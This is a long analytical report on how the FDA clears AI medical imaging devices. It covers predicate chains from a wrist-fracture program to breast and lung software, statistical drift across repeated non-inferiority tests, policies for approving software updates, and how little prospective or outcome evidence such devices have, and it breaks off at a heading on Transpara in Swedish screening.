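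To support the claim, ScreenPoint ran its own reader study. Fourteen radiologists read 240 stored mammograms twice, at least a month apart. The set contained 100 cancers, 100 normal examinations and 40 false alarms that had led doctors to call women back. With the software, the average AUC rose from 0.866 to 0.886, and 12 of the 14 radiologists improved. The company pointed out that OsteoDetect had also reduced both false positives and false negatives in a similar study, and concluded that the result supported substantial equivalence.

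The study provides reasonable evidence that Transpara helps radiologists, but almost none on whether it is as safe and effective as OsteoDetect. No test could run both programs on the same cases, and a gain of 0.020 on mammograms can't usefully be compared with a gain of 0.049 on wrists. The claim that the programs are equivalent rests on the general description of what they do.

That description also leaves out a change in patients, from people with a suspected fracture (OsteoDetect) to women without symptoms who attend screening (Transpara). FDA reviewers look closely at this kind of change. Most people in a screening programme are healthy, and a false alarm exposes them to unnecessary tests. ScreenPoint's study partly addressed this risk by including normal examinations and false alarms, but the wrist device could provide no evidence about it.

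Transpara then became the most popular predicate for CADe/x software. Youssef and colleagues count eight devices for breast lesions and one for prostate cancer among its successors. The chain hardly moved on the breast side after its first link. A single clearance had taken it from the wrist to the breast, so "creep" is a poor name for the change because it suggests many small steps.

### From broken bones to a collapsed lung

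Devices in another branch of the OsteoDetect family, including BoneView, continued to look for fractures for longer. In May 2023 the FDA cleared a new version of GE's Critical Care Suite with BoneView as its predicate. The earlier version could only flag chest X-rays for urgent attention, but the new one also shows clinicians the location of a suspected collapsed lung (pneumothorax).

GE could not use the old version as the predicate for the new one, because triage software belongs to a different legal type. It used the fracture program instead and listed the old version only as a reference device, which can support the comparison. This choice followed from the FDA's practice of grouping devices by what they do for the clinician rather than by disease.

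Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite with Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm* (2023) gives the software's sensitivity as 84.3% and its specificity as 93.2% on 804 chest X-rays. Sensitivity was 96.3% for large collapses and 75.0% for small ones. The AUC was 96.1%, and the 2019 version had scored 96.07% on a set of the same size, so GE seems to have reused its earlier standalone test. The main addition was a study in which ten readers interpreted 400 of the images. Their average AUC rose from 76.8% without the software to 91.3% with it.

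| Device | Task | Predicate | Reader study | Average AUC without and with the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX (2017) | Breast lesions on MRI | None | 19 readers, 111 cases | 0.706 and 0.758 |
| OsteoDetect (2018) | Wrist fractures on X-rays | None | 24 readers, 200 cases | 0.840 and 0.889 |
| Transpara (2018) | Breast cancer on mammograms | OsteoDetect | 14 readers, 240 cases | 0.866 and 0.886 |
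| Critical Care Suite (2023) | Collapsed lung on X-rays | BoneView | 10 readers, 400 cases | 0.768 and 0.913 |

All four studies used stored images, and none followed patients to see whether they fared better.

The FDA's database lists the lung software under product code QBS, "Radiological Computer Assisted Detection/Diagnosis Software For Fracture". A product code is a narrower label within a legal type. RegDataLab's *510(k) K223491* (2023) reproduces the definition of QBS, which mentions suspected fractures but not lungs. Transpara received its own code, QDQ, for lesions suspicious for cancer.

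This inconsistency makes creep harder to find automatically. Lefkovich and Rothenberg propose looking for changes in product codes and regulatory classifications along a chain, and try the method on a surgical robot. It would detect the move from OsteoDetect to Transpara, because the code changed, but not the move from BoneView to the lung software, because both have the code for fractures.

### How much of the charge survives?

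The best reply to the concern about drift is that clearance depends much less on the predicate than the word "equivalent" suggests. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (2024) explains that a legal device type can be broad by design and include several product codes. The FDA has used 26 codes for radiology AI. A predicate lets a new device enter a type, and the maker must then prove what that type's special controls require. For OsteoDetect's type, the maker must show that clinicians detect or diagnose better with the software, using test cases that represent the intended patients. The evidence that Transpara could find breast cancer did not come from wrist X-rays.

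This reply works well for the wrist, breast and lung programs, which all fit the definition of their device type. It fails for some of QuantX's descendants. The FDA defined QuantX's type as software for lesions suspicious for cancer, and that definition, though broad, doesn't cover coronary artery disease or stroke. EchoGo Pro may well have been tested thoroughly on hearts, but its place in the chain needs another explanation.

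Even when a later device fits the definition, the controls chosen for the first device in the chain may not be enough for it. The FDA studied a wrist program and decided that special controls could manage its risks, then applied that decision to almost any finding on almost any medical image. A missed cancer can kill, whereas a missed wrist fracture usually means pain and delayed treatment. A separate De Novo review would have required the agency to consider whether the same controls were enough for cancer screening, though it would probably have taken longer. In 2024, the median De Novo review of an AI device took 372 days, compared with 151 for a 510(k), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Transpara's review took 147 days. FDA reviewers may have questioned ScreenPoint closely about screening during that time, but the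 public summary doesn't record any such questions.

The reply also depends on the quality of the tests, which outsiders often can't judge. Youssef and colleagues found that 56 of the 98 public summaries didn't describe how the maker had established the correct answers for its test cases. Another 27 mentioned experts without giving their qualifications. A doctor who learns that a lung program's predicate was a fracture program will often have little information for checking whether the lung test was sound.

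Finally, the maker of a later version may not have to repeat the most informative test. For Transpara 1.5.0, ScreenPoint ran no new reader study and relied on the one for its predicate, version 1.3.0, according to Innolitics. It tested the new version on its own with stored mammograms, including some from Fujifilm machines, which the earlier version did not cover. Innolitics' *Transpara 1.7.2* (2022) reports that the company used 10,690 stored examinations to show that version 1.7.2 was not meaningfully worse than its predicate. The FDA cleared version 2.1.0 in November 2024. A large trial in Sweden later tested Transpara in breast screening, but these clearances did not require one.

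In the OsteoDetect family, the most obvious changes came with the most evidence. The makers who moved from wrist to breast and from bone to lung had to run new reader studies, while ScreenPoint could update its breast program with standalone tests alone. A map of organs and diseases is good for finding changes of organ or disease, but it can't show whether radiologists work as well with the latest version of a program as they did with the version in the original study.

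## Can a series of small equivalences add up to a large loss?

A series of small equivalences can, in principle, add up to a large loss. A test of whether a new device is "no worse" than an old one has to allow for some loss, so a slightly worse device can pass. If the next maker compares its product only with that device, the test allows a further loss from the lower level. Statisticians call the resulting decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials. Unlike a change of organ or disease, this decline does not show up in a device's stated purpose.

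### The arithmetic of "no worse"

If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The same reasoning fails for "not much worse than", which is what a non-inferiority test examines. Investigators choose a margin, d, which is the largest loss they will accept. They then measure both devices and accept the new one if

lower confidence limit of (new performance − old performance) > −d

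The confidence limit allows for luck in the choice of cases. With a one-sided 95% limit, a device that is worse by exactly d passes only 5% of the time.

If each device can be worse than the one before by a margin of d, the total loss after k generations can reach k × d. For example, if the first device has a sensitivity of 90% and the margin is 2.5 points, sensitivity can fall to 75% after six steps. The last device would then miss 25 of every 100 diseased patients, compared with 10 for the first, even though every maker could truthfully say that its product was within 2.5 points of the previous one.

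A chain is very unlikely to lose that much by luck alone. Six devices in a row, each worse by the full margin, would all pass about once in 64 million attempts. Smaller losses get through far more easily. Suppose that investigators test each device on its own set of 300 diseased cases, that sensitivity is near 90% and that the margin is 5 points. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.9 × 0.1/300 + 0.9 × 0.1/300) ≈ 0.0245, or 2.45 points

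The lower limit lies 1.645 standard errors, or about 4 points, below the observed difference, so the new device passes if it scores no more than about 1 point below the old one. The table shows the chance of passing when the old device's true sensitivity is 90%, and includes a much larger test for comparison.

| True sensitivity of the new device | Chance of passing with 300 cases per device | Chance of passing with 10,000 cases per device |
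|---|---|---|
| 90% (equal) | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 88% | 32% | Almost 100% |
| 86% | 10% | 70% |
| 85% | 5% | 5% |

A third of equally good devices fail the small test, and a third of those that are 2 points worse pass it. Fewer equally good devices fail the large test, but nearly every device that is 2 points worse passes, because a loss of 2 points is within the margin. A narrower margin can prevent this kind of drift, but more data can't.

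Choosing among candidates makes drift more likely. If a company tests five versions of its next program on 300 diseased cases each, and all five have a true sensitivity of 88%, the highest-scoring version will score about 90.2% on average. Submitting that version with that score raises its chance of passing from 32% to about 69%, slightly more than the chance of a single version that really is as good as the old device. If it passes, it becomes the standard for the next round, although its true sensitivity is still 88%. Testing the chosen version again on fresh cases removes the advantage.

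Anything that makes two devices look more alike makes it easier for the worse one to pass as equivalent. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example from drug research, where the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10% if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment. Mistakes in the reference standard can have a similar effect in a test of AI software. A healthy scan wrongly labelled as diseased gives no information about sensitivity, but it is still counted in the measurement and so shrinks the measured difference between the devices.

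### What drug and implant trials suggest

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected 174 non-inferiority trials and used simulation to estimate how well their margins would screen out inferior treatments. If 50% of the new treatments entering trials were worse than their comparators, an average of 36% of those that passed would still be worse. If 69% were worse at the start, the figure would be 52%. These results depend on the assumed starting percentages, so they don't show that medicine has declined, and many of the losses would be small.

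Physical devices carry the same risk. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, warns that bio-creep can occur if investigators test each generation of coronary stents or implanted valves only against the previous one.

One remedy is to keep the original evidence in the comparison. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the older drug's trials against placebo. A maker of AI software could compare its program with the first device in the chain, or with clinicians working unaided. But *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that a finding of non-inferiority adds little when the older treatment lacks strong evidence. If the first device in a chain has evidence only of accuracy, even a perfect series of comparisons can establish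 only that later devices are accurate, not that they benefit patients.

### Six ways to approve an update

*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) uses a simulation to study bio-creep in AI software. In the simulation, a company keeps proposing new versions of a program, some of them worse than the current one. An automatic policy decides whether each version may replace the current one, using only data collected after the company proposed it, so a version can't be approved based on data it has already learned from.

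In Feng and colleagues' model, an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no worse than a set margin allows on any other. Their simulations used sensitivity and specificity as the measures, with a margin of 5 points for each. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, so gradual decline counts as an error even when each step looks harmless.

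Two of their policies limit such errors. The count policy compares a proposal with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. It also has an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each round of tests uses some of the budget, which becomes available again when the round drops out of the window. The ratio policy works similarly but gets extra budget whenever it finds a version clearly better than the last benchmark.

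The results below come from Feng and colleagues' 2019 preprint, which averaged 50 runs of each simulation.

| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the original (fixed baseline) | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
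| Compare with the latest version (moving baseline) | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Count policy | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Ratio policy | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update alternately worsened sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25. Each update was acceptable when compared with the one before it, but every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under the moving baseline, about nine updates passed and sensitivity fell by more than 7 points. Under all the policies that kept the original in the comparison, performance stayed within about a point of where it began.

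The fixed baseline did badly in the second simulation, where proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved. The original version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so once the program had improved, an update much worse than the current version could beat the original. A fixed baseline therefore protects only the starting level. With a moving baseline, recent gains are protected, but performance can slip below where it started. The count and ratio policies did well in both simulations because they take every approved version into account.

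These two policies are slower to accept real progress, however. When every proposal was 4 points better on both measures, their average sensitivity was about 1.5 to 2.5 points lower than that of the two simple baselines. Feng and colleagues also concede that the policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

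The error limits also depend on a stable patient population. In a test where the better of two versions kept changing, the count policy averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. This is a serious limitation, because hospitals change their scanners and their mix of patients. Feng's follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), addresses how to design policies for shifting populations. In December 2020, Feng and a colleague at the University of California, San Francisco, began a project with four FDA researchers on the same general problem. The FDA describes the project on its page *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*.

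### Why real clearances don't follow the model closely

The simulations contain no data from cleared devices, so they show which rules permit drift but not how much has occurred. Many 510(k) applications also lack the direct comparison with an earlier device that the arithmetic requires. ScreenPoint's reader study, for instance, compared radiologists with and without its breast cancer software, but didn't compare the software with its predicate, a wrist-fracture device. The study therefore provided no margin between the two devices to multiply, and its standard was the performance of unaided radiologists, which doesn't fall when an earlier device is poor.

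Fixed performance goals also limit drift. If a type of triage software must have an AUC above 0.95, no series of clearances can bring the tested AUC below that. But as with the fixed baseline in the simulations, a program that scores 0.96 can still be cleared after one that scores 0.99. The limit also depends on the difficulty of the test, because a weaker program can reach the same goal if its maker tests it on easier scans.

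The market also differs from the simulations, in which each new version replaces the old one. A newly cleared device usually competes with its predicate, which may stay on sale, and makers can choose from many predicates, including weak ones. The model fits best when a company compares an update to its own program with the previous version, as ScreenPoint did for Transpara 1.7.2.

### Updates without a new application

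A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews along with the device, lets a company make such updates without returning to the agency each time, provided the plan describes them. Congress gave these plans a specific legal basis in December 2022, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*. For a 510(k) device, the FDA may clear a plan if the device is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate with them.

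The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA's December 2024 version explains these parts in detail. Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data or making it work with another brand of scanner. They must stay within the device's intended use, and the agency recommends including only a limited number of specific changes. For each one, the company sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users, and it sets the pass criteria in advance. Changes may be automatic, although the FDA regards these as more complex.

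Few manufacturers used predetermined change control plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. This figure is weak evidence of later demand because the FDA did not publish its first final guidance on such plans for AI devices until December 2024.

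In the 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the last modified version. This combines the fixed and moving baselines, so it guards against the steady decline in Feng and colleagues' first simulation, but it could still miss the loss of an earlier gain. Suppose the original has a sensitivity of 90% and an update raises it to 95%. Two later updates, each adding support for another scanner, lower it to 93% and then 91%. With a margin of 2.5 points, both later updates could pass against the previous version and the original. The last would fail if the company also had to compare it with the 95% version.

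The outcome also depends on the pass criteria, which the company proposes and the FDA reviews, and on keeping test cases separate from training data, as the guidance recommends. The company must not release an update that fails its test, but it may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself. That exception needs to be narrow because, in the earlier example with 300 cases, a second attempt on fresh cases would raise the chance of accepting a device that is 2 points worse from about a third to just over half.

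The baseline for other devices stays fixed for longer. By law, only the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate, so a competitor may have to compare its product with a version that customers no longer use. But if the company later submits the updated device in a new 510(k) and the FDA clears it, that version can become a predicate too. The FDA doesn't intend to review again whether the earlier updates were adequate, although it does expect a summary of them and of the device's current performance.

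## How many AI devices have been tested prospectively on patients?

Few AI devices have a prospective study on the public record, and almost none have one that was designed to measure patients' health. Lunde, Rawan Abulibdeh and four co-authors looked for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and linked 34 of them (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had results on the trial registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial that evaluated patient outcomes, such as death, serious illness or readmission.

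Other researchers have found prospective evidence for a larger share of devices, mostly between 5% and 10%. The estimates differ mainly because researchers searched different sources and defined "prospective" differently.

### A search that started from trial numbers

Lunde and colleagues combined the FDA's list with a catalogue of AI products kept by the American College of Radiology, and removed duplicates. A program then collected any ClinicalTrials.gov numbers, which identify studies in the US government's public trial registry, from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages. Reviewers checked these links by hand, and the team looked up each number in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The team also searched PubMed separately for device and company names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

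The team classified each of the 34 trials by its primary endpoint, the main result the investigators planned to measure. This was accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 trials, a process measure such as workflow efficiency in three, and a patient outcome in three. A trial that recorded deaths only as a secondary result would not count as a patient-outcome trial. A trial could qualify before anyone had published its results, so the three patient-outcome trials don't necessarily show that the devices benefit patients. The article's main text doesn't name the three devices, and the trial numbers are in a supplementary file.

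The article describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its own table lists four as retrospective. This may be because the entry rule required trials to be registered in advance, and a team can register a study in advance but still use scans collected before it began. Without those four, the share falls to 2.2%.

Radiology lowers the overall share because only three of its 1,059 devices had a linked trial, compared with 12 of 126 cardiovascular devices and six of 62 in neurology. Outside radiology, the share is about 10%. Hospitals keep large archives of scans, so a company can test imaging software without enrolling anyone, and many radiology products only reconstruct or sharpen images. The 34 trials were mostly small. Nine had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine had more than 500. Companies sponsored 32 of them.

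The search finds a trial only if the FDA summary gives its number, so it can miss registered studies that a maker describes without the number or runs after clearance. It would find the Swedish trial of Transpara, for instance, only if ScreenPoint had cited it in the summary of a later version. Lunde and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't get the full text of every summary and didn't look systematically for unregistered studies.

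*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies 8,532 AI-related studies on ClinicalTrials.gov. Many of them may concern products that never went to the FDA, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 34. But searching the registry for product names could find trials that a search starting from FDA summaries would miss.

### What the FDA's summaries contain

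In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) instead read the summaries for 691 devices that the FDA authorised between September 1995 and July 2023. For 323 of these devices (46.7%), the summary gave no study design.

Of the 368 summaries that gave a study design, six cited randomised trials. That is 1.6% of those summaries, the figure the paper reports, and 0.9% of all 691 devices. In 305 summaries, it was clear whether the data were retrospective or prospective. Of these, 252 described retrospective data, 49 prospective data and four both, so 53 devices, or 7.7% of all 691, had at least some prospective data. The median sample size was 300, with a range of 5 to 374,160.

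Lin and colleagues also found three devices with patient outcomes, but they used different criteria from Lunde and colleagues. The matching totals therefore don't confirm each other, and the two sets may have no devices in common. Lin and colleagues included vital signs, such as heart rate, and accepted any result that appeared in the summary. Lunde and colleagues excluded physiological measurements with no link to clinical outcomes and considered only a trial's primary endpoint.

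Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024. The FDA's website reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). For 218 (24%), the documents stated that there was no such study, and for 180 (20%) they gave no information either way.

Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. The other 259 had no stated design. So 53 devices, or 5.9% of the list, had prospective evidence. The earlier count also found 53, but from a shorter list.

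The number of devices tested prospectively is very uncertain because the design of 259 studies is unknown. If those studies were prospective as often as the others, about 109 of the 903 devices (12%) would have prospective evidence. The real figure is probably lower, because a company that enrolled patients in a prospective study has good reason to report it.

A "clinical performance study" may also be retrospective. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reuse the same 903 devices and define the term as a study of safety, effectiveness and real-world performance "in a clinical setting". At least 193 of the 505 studies were retrospective.

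### Why the counts disagree

Two older counts show how much the definition of prospective testing matters. In 2021, Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 devices and found only retrospective studies for 126, according to *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. None of the 54 devices they rated high-risk had a prospective study. In 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked at 292 devices with validation data and classed 148, just over half, as prospectively validated. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that 22 of these had gone through randomised trials.

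Two counts from 2026 fall in between. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries and found prospective evaluations in about 10%. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) put the share at under 20% of 1,016 devices, without giving the exact number.

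| Count | Devices | Source searched | What counted as prospective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (2021), from Stanford HAI | 130 | FDA summaries | Data collected while the device was in use | 4 (3.1%) |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), from MedTech Dive | 292 with validation data | Validation data for authorised devices | Tests in patient care, or data collected after a trial began | 148 (51%) |
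| Lin and colleagues (2025) | 691, to July 2023 | FDA summaries | Summary cites prospective data | 53 (7.7%) |
| Windecker and colleagues (2025) | 903, to August 2024 | FDA website and summaries | Clinical study with a stated prospective or randomised design | 53 (5.9%) |
| Loganathan and colleagues (2026) | 1,016, to December 2024 | FDA summaries | Summary refers to prospective validation | Under 20% |
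| Li and colleagues (2026) | 1,227, to July 2025 | FDA summaries | Summary mentions data collected prospectively to assess performance | About 10% |
| Lunde and colleagues (2026) | 1,357, to December 2025 | Trial numbers in FDA summaries, trial registry, PubMed | Trial registered in advance and linked to the device | 34 (2.5%), 30 of them prospective in design |

IDx-DR, the program for diabetic eye disease, shows how the definitions can conflict. Its maker enrolled 900 patients and then photographed their eyes, so the study was prospective in the usual sense. But PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities* explains that Wu and colleagues reserved the word for data collected while the device was being deployed. On a strict reading, a study that finished before the device went on sale would not qualify. Under the 2024 definition, as MedTech Dive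 describes it, testing before a device enters patient care is retrospective and data collected after a trial starts are prospective, so the IDx-DR study meets both descriptions.

A prospective study doesn't have to involve ordinary patients. Li and colleagues found a device whose maker had tested it prospectively on contrived samples, which are prepared specifically for testing. Wu and colleagues had classed the test as prospective but GPT-4.1 had not, and Li and colleagues agreed with GPT-4.1's classification.

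The count depends as much on the source as on the definition. Lin and colleagues found prospective data for 53 devices authorised by mid-2023. Lunde and colleagues searched for trial numbers and found 30 devices with a prospective trial, although their list extended more than two years later. If their list includes all the earlier devices, the search missed prospective data for at least 23 of the 53.

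The difference is even greater for publications. Lin and colleagues searched for papers by device and manufacturer name, and found at least one for 272 of their 691 devices (39%). Lunde and colleagues counted only 12 devices out of 1,357, because they required a link to a registered trial. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* searched more thoroughly for studies of eye-imaging software sold in Europe, Australia and America, checking the literature for each product, going through manufacturers' websites and writing to the companies. Among 36 products, it found 131 clinical evaluation studies, and only seven products (19%) had none. But published studies are not necessarily prospective, and only 50 of the 131 were independent of the manufacturer.

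Timing accounts for some of the gap too. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counts 1,430 authorisations up to December 2025, 331 of them in that year. A company that got clearance in the autumn and then began a trial would have had nothing to publish by December. Counting authorisations also gives extra weight to updates, which may rely on a study of an earlier version. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* includes seven devices cleared through a "special" 510(k), a shorter review for certain changes to a company's own product. Four of the seven had no reported clinical testing, compared with about a fifth of the devices that went through the ordinary review.

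GPT-4.1 also misread some summaries. Li and colleagues checked its labels against human reviewers on 78 summaries. The reviewers agreed with 82% of its prospective labels and 94% of its negative ones. Because the model labelled 90% of all summaries negative, a 6% error rate among them means many missed prospective studies. If both rates held across all the summaries, the true prospective share would be about 14% rather than 10%. The sample was too small, and too heavily weighted towards prospective and multi-site studies, to support a precise correction.

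### What holds under every definition

Randomised trials are rare in all three counts: six of 691 devices, 12 of 903, and 22 of the 292 with validation data. Different definitions of "prospective" can't explain the spread, because whether a trial was randomised doesn't depend on them. The highest figure may come from a wider search, but even in that count more than nine in ten devices had no randomised trial.

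Evidence on patient outcomes is even rarer. Searches by Lin and colleagues and by Lunde and colleagues covered different material with different criteria, and each found at most three devices with such evidence. Both searches were incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

Most AI devices have no prospective study in their public FDA summary. Estimates of the share with one range from 3% to just under 20%, and correcting for undisclosed study designs or misreadings would not bring any of these estimates near half.

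Contrary to a common claim, most AI devices have some clinical evidence, if retrospective studies count. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical study for 56% of devices, and Li and colleagues found a mention of clinical testing in 54% of summaries. Lunde and colleagues failed to link 97.5% of devices to a registered prospective trial, but this doesn't show that those devices entered use without one, as they write. They also had no comparison group of non-AI devices, so their results can't show that AI is worse than the rest of the market.

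FDA reviewers may have seen evidence that isn't public, because companies' full applications are confidential. The team told AuntMinnie that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". But hospitals can't check unpublished evidence for themselves.

None of the larger counts measures how much the missing studies matter. Lunde and colleagues, for instance, did not record whether each device works without a physician or how closely physicians supervise it. Wu and colleagues graded devices by risk, but their list is less than a tenth as long as the current one.

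### Who was in the test data

For most devices, nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell what kinds of patients the test data came from. Lin and colleagues found demographic details in only 31 of 691 summaries (4.5%). People from racial or ethnic minorities made up less than 20% of participants in 13 of those 31, 20% to 50% in nine, and more than half in the other nine. Lin and colleagues conclude that minorities were under-represented, but the 31 devices whose companies chose to report these details are a poor guide to the other 660, and the right proportion depends on who has the disease.

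*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of 692 devices that found much the same result. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the validation data, 81.6% left out age, and 99.1% left out socioeconomic characteristics.

Knowing who took part is not enough, because a program can work well on average and badly for a particular group. Suppose a program's sensitivity is 70% for a group that makes up one in ten diseased patients, and 92% for everyone else. The overall sensitivity is 89.8%, so the problem is hidden unless the company reports results for that group separately.

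Lin and colleagues found a demographic subgroup analysis for only 60 devices (8.7%). Of these, 49 compared the sexes, 37 compared age groups, 17 compared racial or ethnic groups and one looked at skin tone. Windecker and colleagues found subgroup information more often. Of the 505 devices that had a clinical study, 145 (29%) had information on sex subgroups and 117 (23%) on age subgroups.

A company that reports results by subgroup may still have too few patients in each to draw conclusions. In a typical test of 300 cases, half of them diseased, the group in the example would contribute about 15 diseased patients. The 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 70% would be roughly 47% to 93%, so the test could hardly distinguish the group's sensitivity from everyone else's.

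The registered trials have similar gaps. Lunde and colleagues found subgroup analyses for nine of the 34, with five by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity and none by language. Nearly all the trials excluded children, and many excluded people who didn't speak English. A co-author told AuntMinnie that a third of the radiology trials excluded pregnant women, as did 42% of the cardiovascular ones. The sample had only three radiology trials, so "a third" is one trial and is weak evidence about radiology in general. The exclusions are still a reasonable concern, because a hospital may well use the software on patients whom the trial left out.

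### Reporting since 2021

In 2021 the FDA called for more transparency about AI devices and closer attention to bias. Companies now disclose more about some things, but the share of devices with prospective studies has hardly changed.

Lin and colleagues compared the 437 devices authorised before 2021 with the 254 authorised later. The share with an analysis of demographic bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, and the share that stated whether the data were retrospective or prospective rose from 39% to 52%. The balance between retrospective and prospective studies did not change significantly. Fewer of the newer devices had a peer-reviewed paper (32%, compared with 44% of the earlier ones), but there had been less time to publish one.

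The paper's reported increase in summaries with clinical outcomes is doubtful. Lin and colleagues count five such summaries before 2021 and 28 afterwards, or 33 in all. They define clinical outcomes as patient outcomes, efficiency and cost, yet elsewhere they count only three summaries with patient outcomes and five with efficiency. Cost analyses seem unlikely to account for the other 25.

Salih and colleagues checked summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, such as fairness, robustness and usability. The share with evidence on fairness, which included any comparison of subgroups, rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. They found no trend over time in the odds that a summary covered at least three of the principles (odds ratio 1.02 per year, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19).

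These percentages are probably too high because they leave out the 586 summaries, of 1,105, that contained no relevant evidence. Over the whole period, 130 summaries had evidence on fairness, which is 25% of the remaining 519 but only 12% of all 1,105.

The clearest progress is in testing at more than one hospital or clinic. Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries mentioning it rose from about 20% to over 50% between 1995 and 2025. Such testing helps show whether a program works on different scanners and in different populations, but a company can do it with stored scans. The share of summaries with prospective evaluations stayed at around 10% over the same period. The FDA now authorises far more AI devices, an average of 264 a year from 2023 to 2025 according to Golshani and Joseph, so roughly 26 devices a year have some prospective data and well over 200 have none.

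## What happened when cleared AI tools were tested in practice?

AI tools have had mixed results in hospitals. Early mammography software failed to make US radiologists more accurate, while a recent program helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers with less work. Stroke software has shortened the wait for treatment but has not been proven to improve recovery. Colonoscopy software often finds more polyps, but many of the extra ones are tiny.

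### Early mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998 through PMA, the route for the highest-risk devices. The supporting studies mostly tested whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. Few practices used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

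Results from ordinary practice were disappointing. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 facilities in three US states introduced computer-aided detection (CAD). Specificity there fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but radiologists found cancers at almost the same rate, 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with only 156 cancers in the later period, chance could explain that increase.

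Lehman and colleagues examined a far larger sample of 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four-fifths of them read with CAD. They used cancer registries to identify women who developed breast cancer within a year. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

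Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result, since these radiologists read only 12% of their mammograms without CAD. The study also did not randomly assign women to CAD. It is good evidence that CAD brought no large benefit, but weaker evidence that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers.

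In January 2020 the FDA moved this type of device from Class III to Class II, so new versions could use the 510(k) route. The final order doesn't discuss the studies of CAD in practice.

This history complicates the case against 510(k), because mammography CAD first reached the market through PMA. PMA required more evidence than 510(k), but it did not require evidence that the software would help radiologists in ordinary practice.

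### Transpara in Swedish breast screening

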